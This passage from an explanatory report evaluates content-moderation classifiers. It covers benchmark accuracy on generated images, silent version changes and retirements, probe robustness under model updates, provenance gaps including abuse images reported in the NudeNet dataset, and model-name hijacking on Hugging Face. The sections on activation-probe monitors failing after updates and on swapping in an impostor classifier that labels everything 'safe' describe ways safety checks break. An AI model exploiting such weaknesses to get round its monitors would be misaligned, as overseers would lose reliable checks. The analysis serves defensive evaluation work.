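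Even classifiers that cover a category may do badly on it. Across both sources in UnsafeBench, the average F1 was about 0.76 for sexual content and 0.77 for shocking content, but 0.50 for self-harm, 0.43 for harassment and 0.35 for hate. Some of this gap again comes from the mix of safe and unsafe images, since only 16% of the images in the hate category were unsafe. In that category, Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, which is better than its F1 of 0.53 suggests. GPT-4V missed only 14% of the unsafe images but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones.

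The missed images included tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic cartoon. Qu and colleagues write that Q16 and GPT-4V both missed 58 hateful images, but GPT-4V's error rate implies that it missed only about 23 of the 160. The 58 are probably the images that at least one of the two classifiers missed.

A list of forbidden content can't cover every harm. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) examines generated pictures that seem harmless but look like photographic evidence for a false claim. A fake picture of a flooded airport, for example, contains nothing that a classifier for nudity or violence should flag.

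What counts as harmful also varies between places. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South collected generated images they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2, Google's image guard model, classified 55.5% of them as safe. It only checks for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so some of the images it missed fell outside those categories. But it performed worst on sexually explicit images, which it is supposed to catch.

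### Tests on newer generators

UnsafeBench's tools and images date from about 2022 and 2023. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) tested three moderation models on 1,500 pictures from five downloadable generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. At least four people rated each picture, and they agreed much more closely than the UnsafeBench annotators had. Their agreement score was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence and 0.61 for hate speech.

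The table shows the share of harmful pictures that each model caught at a threshold of 0.5, followed by its AUC.

| Harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% (AUC 92%) | 70.7% (AUC 83%) | 20.1% (AUC 50%) |
| Violence | 68.6% (AUC 94%) | 63.4% (AUC 81%) | 37.2% (AUC 79%) |
| Self-harm | 14.9% (AUC 95%) | 64.9% (AUC 71%) | 58.5% (AUC 68%) |
| Hate speech | 4.3% (AUC 49%) | 6.8% (AUC 53%) | 56.0% (AUC 64%) |

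OpenAI's service missed about 70% of the sexual pictures, even though it ranked pictures better than the other two. By the study's figures, it flagged 57 of the 1,500 pictures as sexual, and 56 of those flags were correct. With so few wrong flags, the threshold could have been lowered to catch more sexual pictures, though this would have added some wrong flags. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold, and OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag may use a different one.

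The researchers counted even mildly sexual pictures as harmful, which makes the miss rate look worse. About 56 of the 183 sexual pictures were mild. The service caught 56 pictures in total, and even if all of them were among the other 127, it would still have missed more than half of those 127.

Changing the threshold would not fix the hate speech results. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no hate category for images, so the researchers used each model's highest score in any category instead. Rekognition was right every time it flagged hate speech but caught very little of it. All three models did no better than guessing on pictures of harmful stereotypes.

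Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly partly because they were trained on real-world images. This is plausible, but the study included no photographs for comparison. OpenAI's high AUC for sexual content, violence and self-harm also counts against the idea that every classifier does poorly on generated images.

A newer generator can produce more harmful pictures from the same prompts. Some recent generators build on multimodal language models, which handle slang and long descriptions better. Leng and colleagues tested pictures with the hosted moderation service they had chosen because it agreed best with human labels. On one set of detailed harmful prompts, it flagged 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 61% of those from Janus Pro, which builds on a multimodal language model. A classifier that missed the same share of harmful pictures from both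 generators would let through about twice as many from Janus Pro.

### Do classifiers also wrongly flag more generated images?

The tests on newer generators provide more evidence about missed harm than about wrong flags. The best evidence on wrong flags comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who ran four classifiers on 7.94 million generated images and 1.5 million photographs. They were collecting training data for an image generator, so most of the pictures were probably harmless. The table shows the share each classifier flagged.

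| Classifier | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 3.4% | 12.8% |

All four classifiers flagged generated images more often than photographs. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 12.8% of generated images and 3.4% of photographs. The generated images may have contained more harmful content, since they came from different sources than the photographs and nobody labelled them by hand.

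Disagreements between the classifiers suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. At least one of the four flagged about 16% of the generated images, compared with 6% of the photographs. Among the generated images that LlavaGuard labeled safe, at least one other classifier flagged 14.7%, but two or more flagged only 1.0%. Most of those flags came from Llama Guard 3 alone. It may have a stricter policy, but a deployer would want people to review a sample of those flags before letting it block anything.

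### Does training on generated images help?

Qu and colleagues tried to fix the problems they found by training LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. The resulting classifier, PerspectiveVision, reached an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20%, while GPT-4V scored 0.717. GPT-4V was also slow and expensive, at about $20 and 50 minutes per 1,000 images.

On five other image sets, the paper reports an average F1 of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the individual scores average 0.815 and 0.789, so PerspectiveVision's lead was larger than reported. Three of the five sets also seem to contain only harmful images, so a classifier could get a perfect F1 on them by flagging everything. Both classifiers scored much lower on the two more informative sets. On a collection of morally charged photographs, PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and GPT-4V scored 0.532. On the 800 generated images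 used to train MultiHeaded, they scored 0.675 and 0.577.

The team credits the better result on the 800 images to the generated images in PerspectiveVision's training data. That may be right, but PerspectiveVision also learned from thousands of web images with the same labels. To isolate the benefit of the generated images, the team would have needed to train a second version without them.

SafeVision, a guard model from Xu and colleagues, suggests that a classifier can do well on generated images without training on many of them. Its main training set came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images that predates today's generators. The team tested it on 2,863 pictures, of which 2,213 came from generators such as FLUX.1 and Janus Pro. It classified 91.3% of the whole set correctly, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o. Even if it got all 650 real pictures right, it classified at least 88.7% of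 the generated ones correctly.

SafeVision's developers chose and labelled the test images themselves, so an independent test might show weaker results. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that training on real-world images makes a classifier unreliable on generated ones. SafeVision is built on a large vision-language model, which was trained on far more kinds of images than a small classifier like NudeNet.

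Some newer guard models are trained on both real and generated images. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard on about 28,000 such images, along with similar amounts of text and of text paired with images. They argue that earlier guard models learned too much from text. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) similarly reports that existing vision-language guard models struggle to judge images without text. A deployer that checks finished images without accompanying text should test the guard model on images alone, because a model that scores well on captioned images may do worse without the captions.

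### Generated video

Tests on video are beginning to evaluate real and generated clips separately. *SafeLens* (2026), which presents a video guard model, uses real clips during development and keeps a set of generated clips for the final test. Deployers could usefully copy this design, because it measures how a classifier tuned on real clips performs on the kind of material their product will show.

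Checking a video one frame at a time can also fail because a single frame may not show whether the clip is harmful. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests generators that turn a starting picture and a prompt into a short clip. One starting picture shows a pair of hands next to a knife. With one prompt the hands chop vegetables, and with another the person stabs themselves. An image classifier that sees only the starting picture can't tell which clip will follow, even if it recognises generated images well. The deployer has to check the prompt together with the picture, or check the finished clip.

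## What happens when the classifier or the model it depends on changes?

A classifier that does well in a deployer's tests can behave differently a year later, even if the deployer has changed nothing. The supplier may retrain the classifier. Some classifiers take another model's embeddings as input, so an update to that model changes what the classifier receives. Either change can alter a product's decisions without any error message. The supplier may also withdraw the classifier, which is easy to notice because requests to the service fail.

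### When the supplier retrains the classifier

Jigsaw retrained Perspective while the service was running, and users couldn't stay on an old version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but warned that it couldn't notify users of every one, so scores might change unannounced.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. The researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening (the "prompt") and a continuation. The collection's makers had published Perspective's scores for it in September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023.

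| | Published scores | Scores in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Prompts labelled non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the fall calculated from its counts is 46%. A deployer that blocked whole sentences at a threshold of 0.75 would have blocked 79% fewer in 2023, even though neither the text nor the deployer's code had changed.

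The fall would probably be smaller in an ordinary product. RealToxicityPrompts used the old scores to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. Most web text is harmless, so a sample picked for high scores contains many harmless sentences that the old version scored too high. A better version would score those lower.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about an operating system for small devices fell from 0.77 to 0.02. The prompts whose scores rose most contained obvious profanity that the old version had missed. But these examples come from only the ten largest changes in each direction. Nobody relabelled the prompts by hand, so the study can't show whether the newer version was more accurate overall.

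Even an improvement to a classifier can mislead anyone who compares old scores with new ones. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often language models produced toxic text, and kept each model's scores from when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic, although its outputs were the same. A deployer would make the same mistake by comparing this year's flag rate for a new chatbot with last year's for an old one.

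### Pinning a version

Version pinning means fixing the exact version of a model so that it changes only when the deployer decides. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists two names for its classifier. OpenAI can point the alias omni-moderation-latest to a newer model at any time, while omni-moderation-2024-09-26 is a dated version that a deployer can pin. The page listed no other dated version in 2026, so both names presumably led to the same model.

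OpenAI says in its developer guide that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind its moderation service, and that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only an alias, whose underlying model may change. They overlook the dated version, but many deployers probably use the alias because the code examples in OpenAI's guide do. A software library from Mozilla.ai also uses the alias by default, according to its page *OpenAI moderation guardrail*. Another default is to reject content when any category scores above 0.5. A developer who keeps both defaults applies a fixed threshold to scores that OpenAI may change.

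An alias ending in "stable" isn't necessarily safer than one ending in "latest". OpenAI's previous text classifier had both, and OpenAI eventually pointed them to the same model, text-moderation-007.

### When the supplier withdraws the classifier

Pinning a hosted classifier works only while the supplier keeps that version running. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would retire text-moderation-007 and its two aliases, and it shut down all three on 27 October 2025. Even deployers who had pinned text-moderation-007 had to switch. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. In November 2026, its list of upcoming retirements included no moderation models.

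A replacement classifier rarely behaves like the old one. OpenAI's new model added categories of harm and recalibrated the scores, so a deployer that changed only the model's name in its code would have kept thresholds chosen for the old scores. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs before switching.

Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027, three years after announcing the decision, and recommends Azure AI Content Safety as the replacement. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service's classifiers support only English, while the new ones support many languages. But the new service has no built-in list of banned terms. A deployer that relied on the old list would have to supply its own list or trust the new classifiers to catch the same words.

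Jigsaw is closing Perspective without a successor. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool like this has fallen.

Users will lose Perspective, a free classifier that covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, including for the comment sections of major newspapers. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, covers seven languages. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. A replacement that processes whole comments could therefore flag abuse that Perspective never scored, even if it scored all other text the same way.

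The closure also makes old results impossible to check, because nobody will be able to rescore the texts. To preserve some of this evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive also includes record identifiers and details of the queries, but not the texts. Researchers have to get those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

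A deployer can run a possible replacement on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive can't show how Perspective would have scored the deployer's own traffic, or recreate the earlier versions behind many published findings. Until 31 December, a deployer that still uses Perspective can score a sample of its own messages and save the results to compare with a replacement's.

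### Can a tiny change in embeddings ruin a classifier?

LAION's image classifier uses embeddings from CLIP, and some text classifiers similarly use the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a message. The simplest of these classifiers is a linear probe. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the embedding, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A linear probe adds very little computation because the language model has already produced the embedding. But the probe's weights were learned from one model's embeddings, so an update to that model could make them wrong.

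Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a very small change in embeddings can make a classifier fail. They trained linear probes on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, and scaled every embedding to a length of 1. They then altered the test embeddings to imitate a model update. According to the paper, a change of size 0.02, which turns an embedding by about 1 degree, cut the AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the probes made 72% of their mistakes with a confidence above 0.8.

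The formulas in the paper's appendix don't fit this result. They describe three kinds of simulated change that turn an embedding by very different angles. If the result were right, almost any update would break a classifier of this kind, and the classifier's average confidence would give little warning.

| Simulated change | What it does | Turn at size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds separate random noise to each number in each embedding | about 31° |
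| Directional | Adds the same small vector to every embedding | about 1° |
| Subspace | Rotates all the embeddings in the same way | about 2° |

The smaller of the two language models produced an embedding of 896 numbers for each comment. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each number has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has a length of 1, so the embedding turns by about 31 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.6). The paper's figure of 1 degree would be right only if 0.02 were the length of the whole change.

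By the paper's own estimate, even this much noise shouldn't reduce the classifier to guessing. The appendix assumes that a typical comment scores about 1 unit from the boundary between toxic and harmless, and its figures imply noise of about 0.6 units. That would push such a comment across the boundary only about 5% of the time. The true share depends on the classifier's weights, so accuracy could fall substantially, but a fall to 50% is hard to explain.

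The directional result is even stranger, because the AUC should barely change. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes every score by the same amount, so a toxic comment that scored higher than a harmless one still does. The paper then scales the embeddings back to a length of 1, which should change the order of the scores only slightly. Yet the paper reports AUCs between about 46% and 52% for all three kinds of change at their largest size.

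The team's code therefore probably did something different from what the appendix describes. A mismatch in embedding size also suggests this. The appendix gives a size of 1,024 numbers for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two language models, whereas *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) gives 2,560.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. But they compared a small model without this training to a much larger one with it, so the size difference could explain the result. They acknowledge that their simulated changes may not resemble real updates and list the size of real changes as an open question.

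### What real model updates do

Tests on real updates show much smaller losses in AUC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four language models to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's answers.

In the reasoning models, the embedding of a given prompt had rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, which includes the 31 degrees produced by Sahoo and colleagues' random noise at size 0.02. Yet the probes' AUC on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words, changed by no more than 0.011 for these models and by between −0.006 and +0.027 for the chat models. A linear probe's score depends on only one direction among thousands, so an update can move an embedding a long way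 without changing the score much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found similar stability in probes that classify statements as true or false.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found larger losses. The study tested frozen probes for four tasks on two language models, in 2,520 combinations of task, update and other settings. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources, barely lowered the AUC. The median drop was 0.006 or less, and no probe's AUC fell below 0.70.

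Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did more damage. The median loss was about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the method. Between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and 13.75% fell below 0.70. Losses varied widely by task. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

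The two studies may disagree partly because they placed their probes differently. A language model processes text in layers, and a probe takes its input from one of them. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and counted the results from all of them, including some that may have been fragile. In both studies, a probe retrained on the updated model did well, so the model still contained the information needed to detect harm.

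But a product's decisions can change even when the AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a real successor. In 18 tests on 16 updates, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

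If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, the number of wrong flags in the earlier example of one million messages, 995,000 of them harmless, would rise from about 10,000 to about 150,000. If the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, raising every score by about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this. The AUC doesn't change if the scores of harmful messages rise by the same amount.

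Tsatsos found the same problem. At a fixed threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Their AUC on the wider test that included those prompts changed by at most 0.042. Sahoo and colleagues are therefore right that an update can silently break a safety check, but a misplaced threshold is a more likely cause than a classifier that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text.

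A misplaced threshold is also much easier to fix. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reached. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all of their first nine tests, eight of which had gone wrong. The same method should work after a supplier retrains a hosted classifier, because it needs only the new scores.

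The stored prompts have to resemble the product's own harmless traffic. Alpman and Altun set a threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset and found that it produced too many false alarms on the harmless prompts in XSTest. A deployer also needs labelled harmful examples to measure how much harmful content the classifier now misses.

Moving a probe to an unrelated language model is harder because the new model's embeddings may contain a different number of values. Alpman and Altun ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and used the results to calculate a rotation from one model's embeddings to the other's. On their main tests of prompts, including XSTest, the converted probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. Alpman and Altun still recommend training a new probe when labelled examples are available, because it takes little compute and usually works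 better.

### The case for updating

A classifier that is pinned and never updated also gets worse, because people keep inventing slurs and coded insults. Hartmann and colleagues object to Jigsaw retraining Perspective silently, but accept that changes in language justified the updates.

A pinned classifier also keeps its old mistakes. If Jigsaw had let deployers pin the 2020 version of Perspective, those who did would still be blocking an Indonesian football club.

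Suppliers sometimes reduce the kinds of bias that audits find. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes adding 69,000 artificial examples to an earlier model's training data. Some were built from sentences that were hateful when the subject was a group of people and harmless when it was an object such as a black blanket. The additions reduced bias somewhat and raised the model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. When OpenAI released its current model in 2024, it reported a 42% improvement on an internal multilingual test and better results in 98% of the 40 languages tested. These are the supplier's own figures, but a deployer with many users outside the English-speaking world would have had good reason to switch.

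Pinning is therefore most useful for controlling when a change happens. A deployer can keep the old version running while it scores the same labelled sample with the new one, sets new thresholds and checks the groups and languages that matter to its product. If the classifier is hosted, the deployer can't put this off forever. Once OpenAI announces a retirement, for example, the deployer may have only six months to finish the comparison.

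## Can a deployer find out where a classifier came from and what went into it?

Pinning a classifier to one version stops it from changing, but the deployer may still not know who made it, what data it was trained on or whether the downloaded file is the one its maker published. Suppliers disclose very different amounts, and a classifier's popularity is a poor guide to how much its maker has disclosed. One NSFW classifier had 6.2 million downloads in one month, although its maker has published almost nothing about the images it was trained on.

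### What a full record would contain

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a document that accompanies its files. A complete record of a safety classifier's provenance would cover:

- **The maker:** who built the classifier, and who will answer questions or fix faults.
- **The training data:** where the examples came from, when, and in which languages.
- **The labellers:** who they were and what instructions they followed. The instructions are the classifier's working definition of harm, and in Perspective's case they differed from the published definition.
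- **The parent models:** which earlier models the maker started from.
- **The licence and intended use:** what the deployer may do with the classifier, and what the maker designed it for.
- **A file fingerprint:** a short code calculated from the file, which ties the rest of the record to one exact copy.

The table compares the public pages for four downloadable classifiers: Unitary's *Detoxify*, Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* and notAI-tech's *NudeNet*.

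| Classifier | Training data | Labelling | Parent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Public data from three Jigsaw competitions | Up to 10 annotators per comment; rating scale published | BERT, RoBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa |
| Falconsai's classifier | About 80,000 "proprietary" images | Not given | Google's ViT |
| Stable Diffusion checker | "More information needed" | Not given | CLIP |
| NudeNet 3.4.2 | Not given | Not given | Ultralytics' YOLOv8 |

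Detoxify is by far the best documented of the four. Its developer, the content moderation company Unitary, names the datasets, publishes the training code and warns that the classifier tends to flag swearing whatever the writer's intent. Unitary lists research and helping human moderators among the intended uses, but not automatic blocking.

Falconsai's card is long but leaves out most of what a deployer needs. It gives the learning rate and the number of images per training step but doesn't define "nsfw", so a deployer can't tell whether the labellers would have put a bikini photograph in that class.

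The card also reports an accuracy of 98.04%. Its figures for the test's speed and duration imply a test set of 16,000 images, of which the classifier got 314 wrong. Because 16,000 is exactly a fifth of 80,000, Falconsai probably held back part of its own collection for the test, so the result may not carry over to pictures from elsewhere. The card also doesn't give separate rates for missed harmful images and wrongly flagged harmless ones. If half the test images were harmful, the classifier could have reached the same accuracy by missing 3.9% of them and wrongly flagging nothing, or by missing nothing and wrongly flagging 3.9% of the harmless ones.

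Whoever filled in the Stable Diffusion checker's card apparently knew little about the checker. The card has "More information needed" for the developer, the licence, the training data and the test data. Its section on bias opens with a general warning about language models, although the checker classifies images. The card also advises against using the checker with the transformers software library, then gives sample code that loads it with that library.

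Some suppliers fall between these extremes. Clarifai's *NSFW Visual Classifier*, a hosted service, discloses its network design, the size of its internal dataset (about 8 million images), and its scope (nudity only). The model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* explains that Meta cut the guard model out of a larger one, Llama 4 Scout, and trained it partly on data from two earlier Llama Guard models. But Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the data behind Llama 4 only in broad categories, such as public web data, licensed data, and public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

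A good record of what went into a classifier can help a deployer predict where it will fail. In the study of hate speech on Twitter, classifiers tended to do better where research datasets covered the same targets as real hate speech. But the prediction is rough, so a deployer would have to test even a perfectly documented classifier. Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that researchers still understand little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in a finished product.

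### Abuse images in the NudeNet dataset

An undocumented dataset can also contain illegal material. Developers trained a nudity classifier on the NudeNet dataset, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors, according to its report *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* dates the report to 24 October 2025.

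The charity found nearly 680 abuse images, about one in a thousand. It used image-matching software and manual review, and did not search for images it had never seen before, so the true number could be higher.

The dataset had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The charity sent the site a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked at 50 of these and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Two image classifier studies described earlier, one on artistic nudes and one on generated images, also tested NudeNet.

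Anyone who downloaded the dataset may still have the abuse images, because its removal from Academic Torrents doesn't affect existing copies. A deployer who installed only the classifier did not receive the images, since its file contains learned weights, not pictures. The classifier's accuracy is probably much the same as it would have been without the abuse images, which made up only 0.1% of the data. Their presence also doesn't make NudeNet a detector of child abuse material, which is a separate task.

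A deployer who objects to using a product of this data will find the current NudeNet package harder to check. The package contains a detector that marks body parts, and notAI-tech's page for it doesn't name the training data. The page does publish a fingerprint for each file, so a deployer can confirm exactly which detector it has, but not whether the abuse images helped to train it. Ecosyste.ms' *notAI-tech/NudeNet issues and pull requests* lists a user's request for details of the detector's dataset, which had been open for four months in January 2025.

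Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily help. The charity could check NudeNet's images because anyone could download them, but outsiders can't inspect Falconsai's 80,000 images or Clarifai's 8 million, so the lack of a similar finding about those collections is weak evidence that they contain no abuse images. The charity's director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable". A deployer could ask the supplier whether it compared its training images with lists of known abuse images.

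Public datasets attract more criticism partly because people can examine them. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about Perspective, whose faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. They warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than classifiers nobody can inspect.

### Inherited definitions

A classifier's notion of harm comes from the definition used to label its training data. Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions between 2018 and 2020. Annotators rated these comments using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A deployer who replaces Jigsaw's Perspective with Detoxify therefore gets a new supplier but largely the same definition of toxicity, which is a poor fit for a policy on hate speech.

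Deployers can also inherit corrections. Jigsaw's second competition, in 2019, asked developers to reduce the false alarms caused by naming an identity. Unitary offers an "original" Detoxify model, trained on the 2018 data, and an "unbiased" one, trained on the 2019 data. The original is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name toxic-bert. Its page showed about 670,000 downloads in a month. Many of its users may not realise that Unitary also offers a model trained to reduce false alarms about identity.

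Perspective's definition spread further because researchers used its scores as labels to train new classifiers, then compared those classifiers' output with Perspective's. Of the 223 studies that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text.

This can hide a mistake. Suppose people would label 100 of 1,000 messages harmful. Classifier A flags those 100, but also flags 40 harmless messages that contain the word "queer". Researchers then train classifier B on A's labels, and B learns to flag the same 140 messages. Classifier C, trained on human labels, flags only the 100 harmful ones.

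| | F1 against A's labels | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier B | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Classifier C | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Measured against A's labels, B looks perfect and C seems to miss 40 harmful messages. A deployer who chose by this test would pick B, which wrongly flags every harmless message containing "queer". More test data from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because A would mislabel the new messages in the same way.

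Filtering can make this worse, as it may have done for African-American English. If a developer also uses A to filter a language model's training text, a guard model built on that language model may learn A's mistake. A test scored by A would then count the mistake as correct.

Hartmann and colleagues base their account of this loop on published methods and haven't measured how much error it adds. Real classifiers also copy their teachers imperfectly, so B would probably correct some of A's mistakes and make new ones. Even so, a deployer can remedy the problem cheaply by having people label the test messages without seeing any classifier's score.

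### Two related classifiers are not two independent checks

Some deployers might run a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful messages, and the product blocks a message if either one flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same messages, the product still misses 20%.

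Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If both classifiers have a miss rate of *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of harmful messages that both classifiers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. In the earlier example of one million messages with 5,000 harmful ones, these two would let through 600 harmful messages, compared with 200 for independent classifiers.

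A shared origin is a good reason to expect two classifiers' errors to be highly correlated. Detoxify and Perspective share Jigsaw's approach to labelling. Llama Guard 4 shares training data with the Llama Guard 3 models, so running both versions would probably add less protection than running two unrelated models. LAION's image classifier and the Stable Diffusion checker both start from CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP gives a harmful picture almost the same embedding as a harmless one, neither classifier can tell them apart.

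Classifiers built on the same model can still make different mistakes. Those two CLIP-based classifiers, for example, had very different error rates for photographs of women. Unrelated classifiers can also share a weakness, and all five commercial text services in the 2025 audit missed a lot of implicit hate. A deployer can check how far two classifiers' failures overlap by running both on labelled harmful examples and counting how many both miss.

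### Is it the right file?

A record is useful only if it describes the file the deployer has. Model names on Hugging Face combine the publisher and the model, as in unitary/toxic-bert. Software often downloads a model by this name alone, so whoever controls the name can decide which file the software receives.

Saraf and Balassiano's *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025) showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model under the old address. The two researchers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still offered, and both platforms deployed the replacement models. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names somebody could take over.

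The takeover is hardest to notice when a publisher has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the deployer's software keeps working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and someone else registers it, the redirect stops and the software receives the stranger's model instead. The researchers demonstrated this with models containing hidden code, but a replacement safety classifier could do harm without any, by labeling everything "safe".

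Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began daily scans for models whose publishers had disappeared. The researchers warned that anyone who downloads models by name alone was still at risk.

An impostor can also use a new name that resembles a trusted one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a malicious copy that appeared within weeks, with a model card copied almost word for word from the original. It became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in two machine-like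 patterns. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the copy, according to The Hacker News (2026). A convincing model card and a high download count are therefore not good evidence of who made a file.

Most copies are probably made in good faith, but they can still differ from the original. The publisher project-free-llama offers a copy of Meta's guard model, accompanied by a *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*. tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4* is a quantised, or compressed, version. Meta's published results describe the original, so a deployer who uses the compressed version needs to test it separately. Microsoft's model catalogue also includes the Falconsai classifier, which its *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection* page labels "Version: 1". That label alone doesn't show which of Falconsai's files Microsoft copied.

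Even the original publisher can change a file without changing its name. In June 2021, Unitary corrected a "wrong activation function" in *toxic-bert*, according to the file history. The activation function is the last step, which turns the model's raw numbers into scores. Unitary didn't name the function, but the usual mistake in such models is softmax, which forces the scores for all categories to add up to 1. A comment that was clearly both obscene and insulting could then score at most 0.5 in each category and pass under a threshold of 0.7. Unitary also warns that its models on Hugging Face give different results from the ones in its software library.

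### What fingerprints and signatures prove

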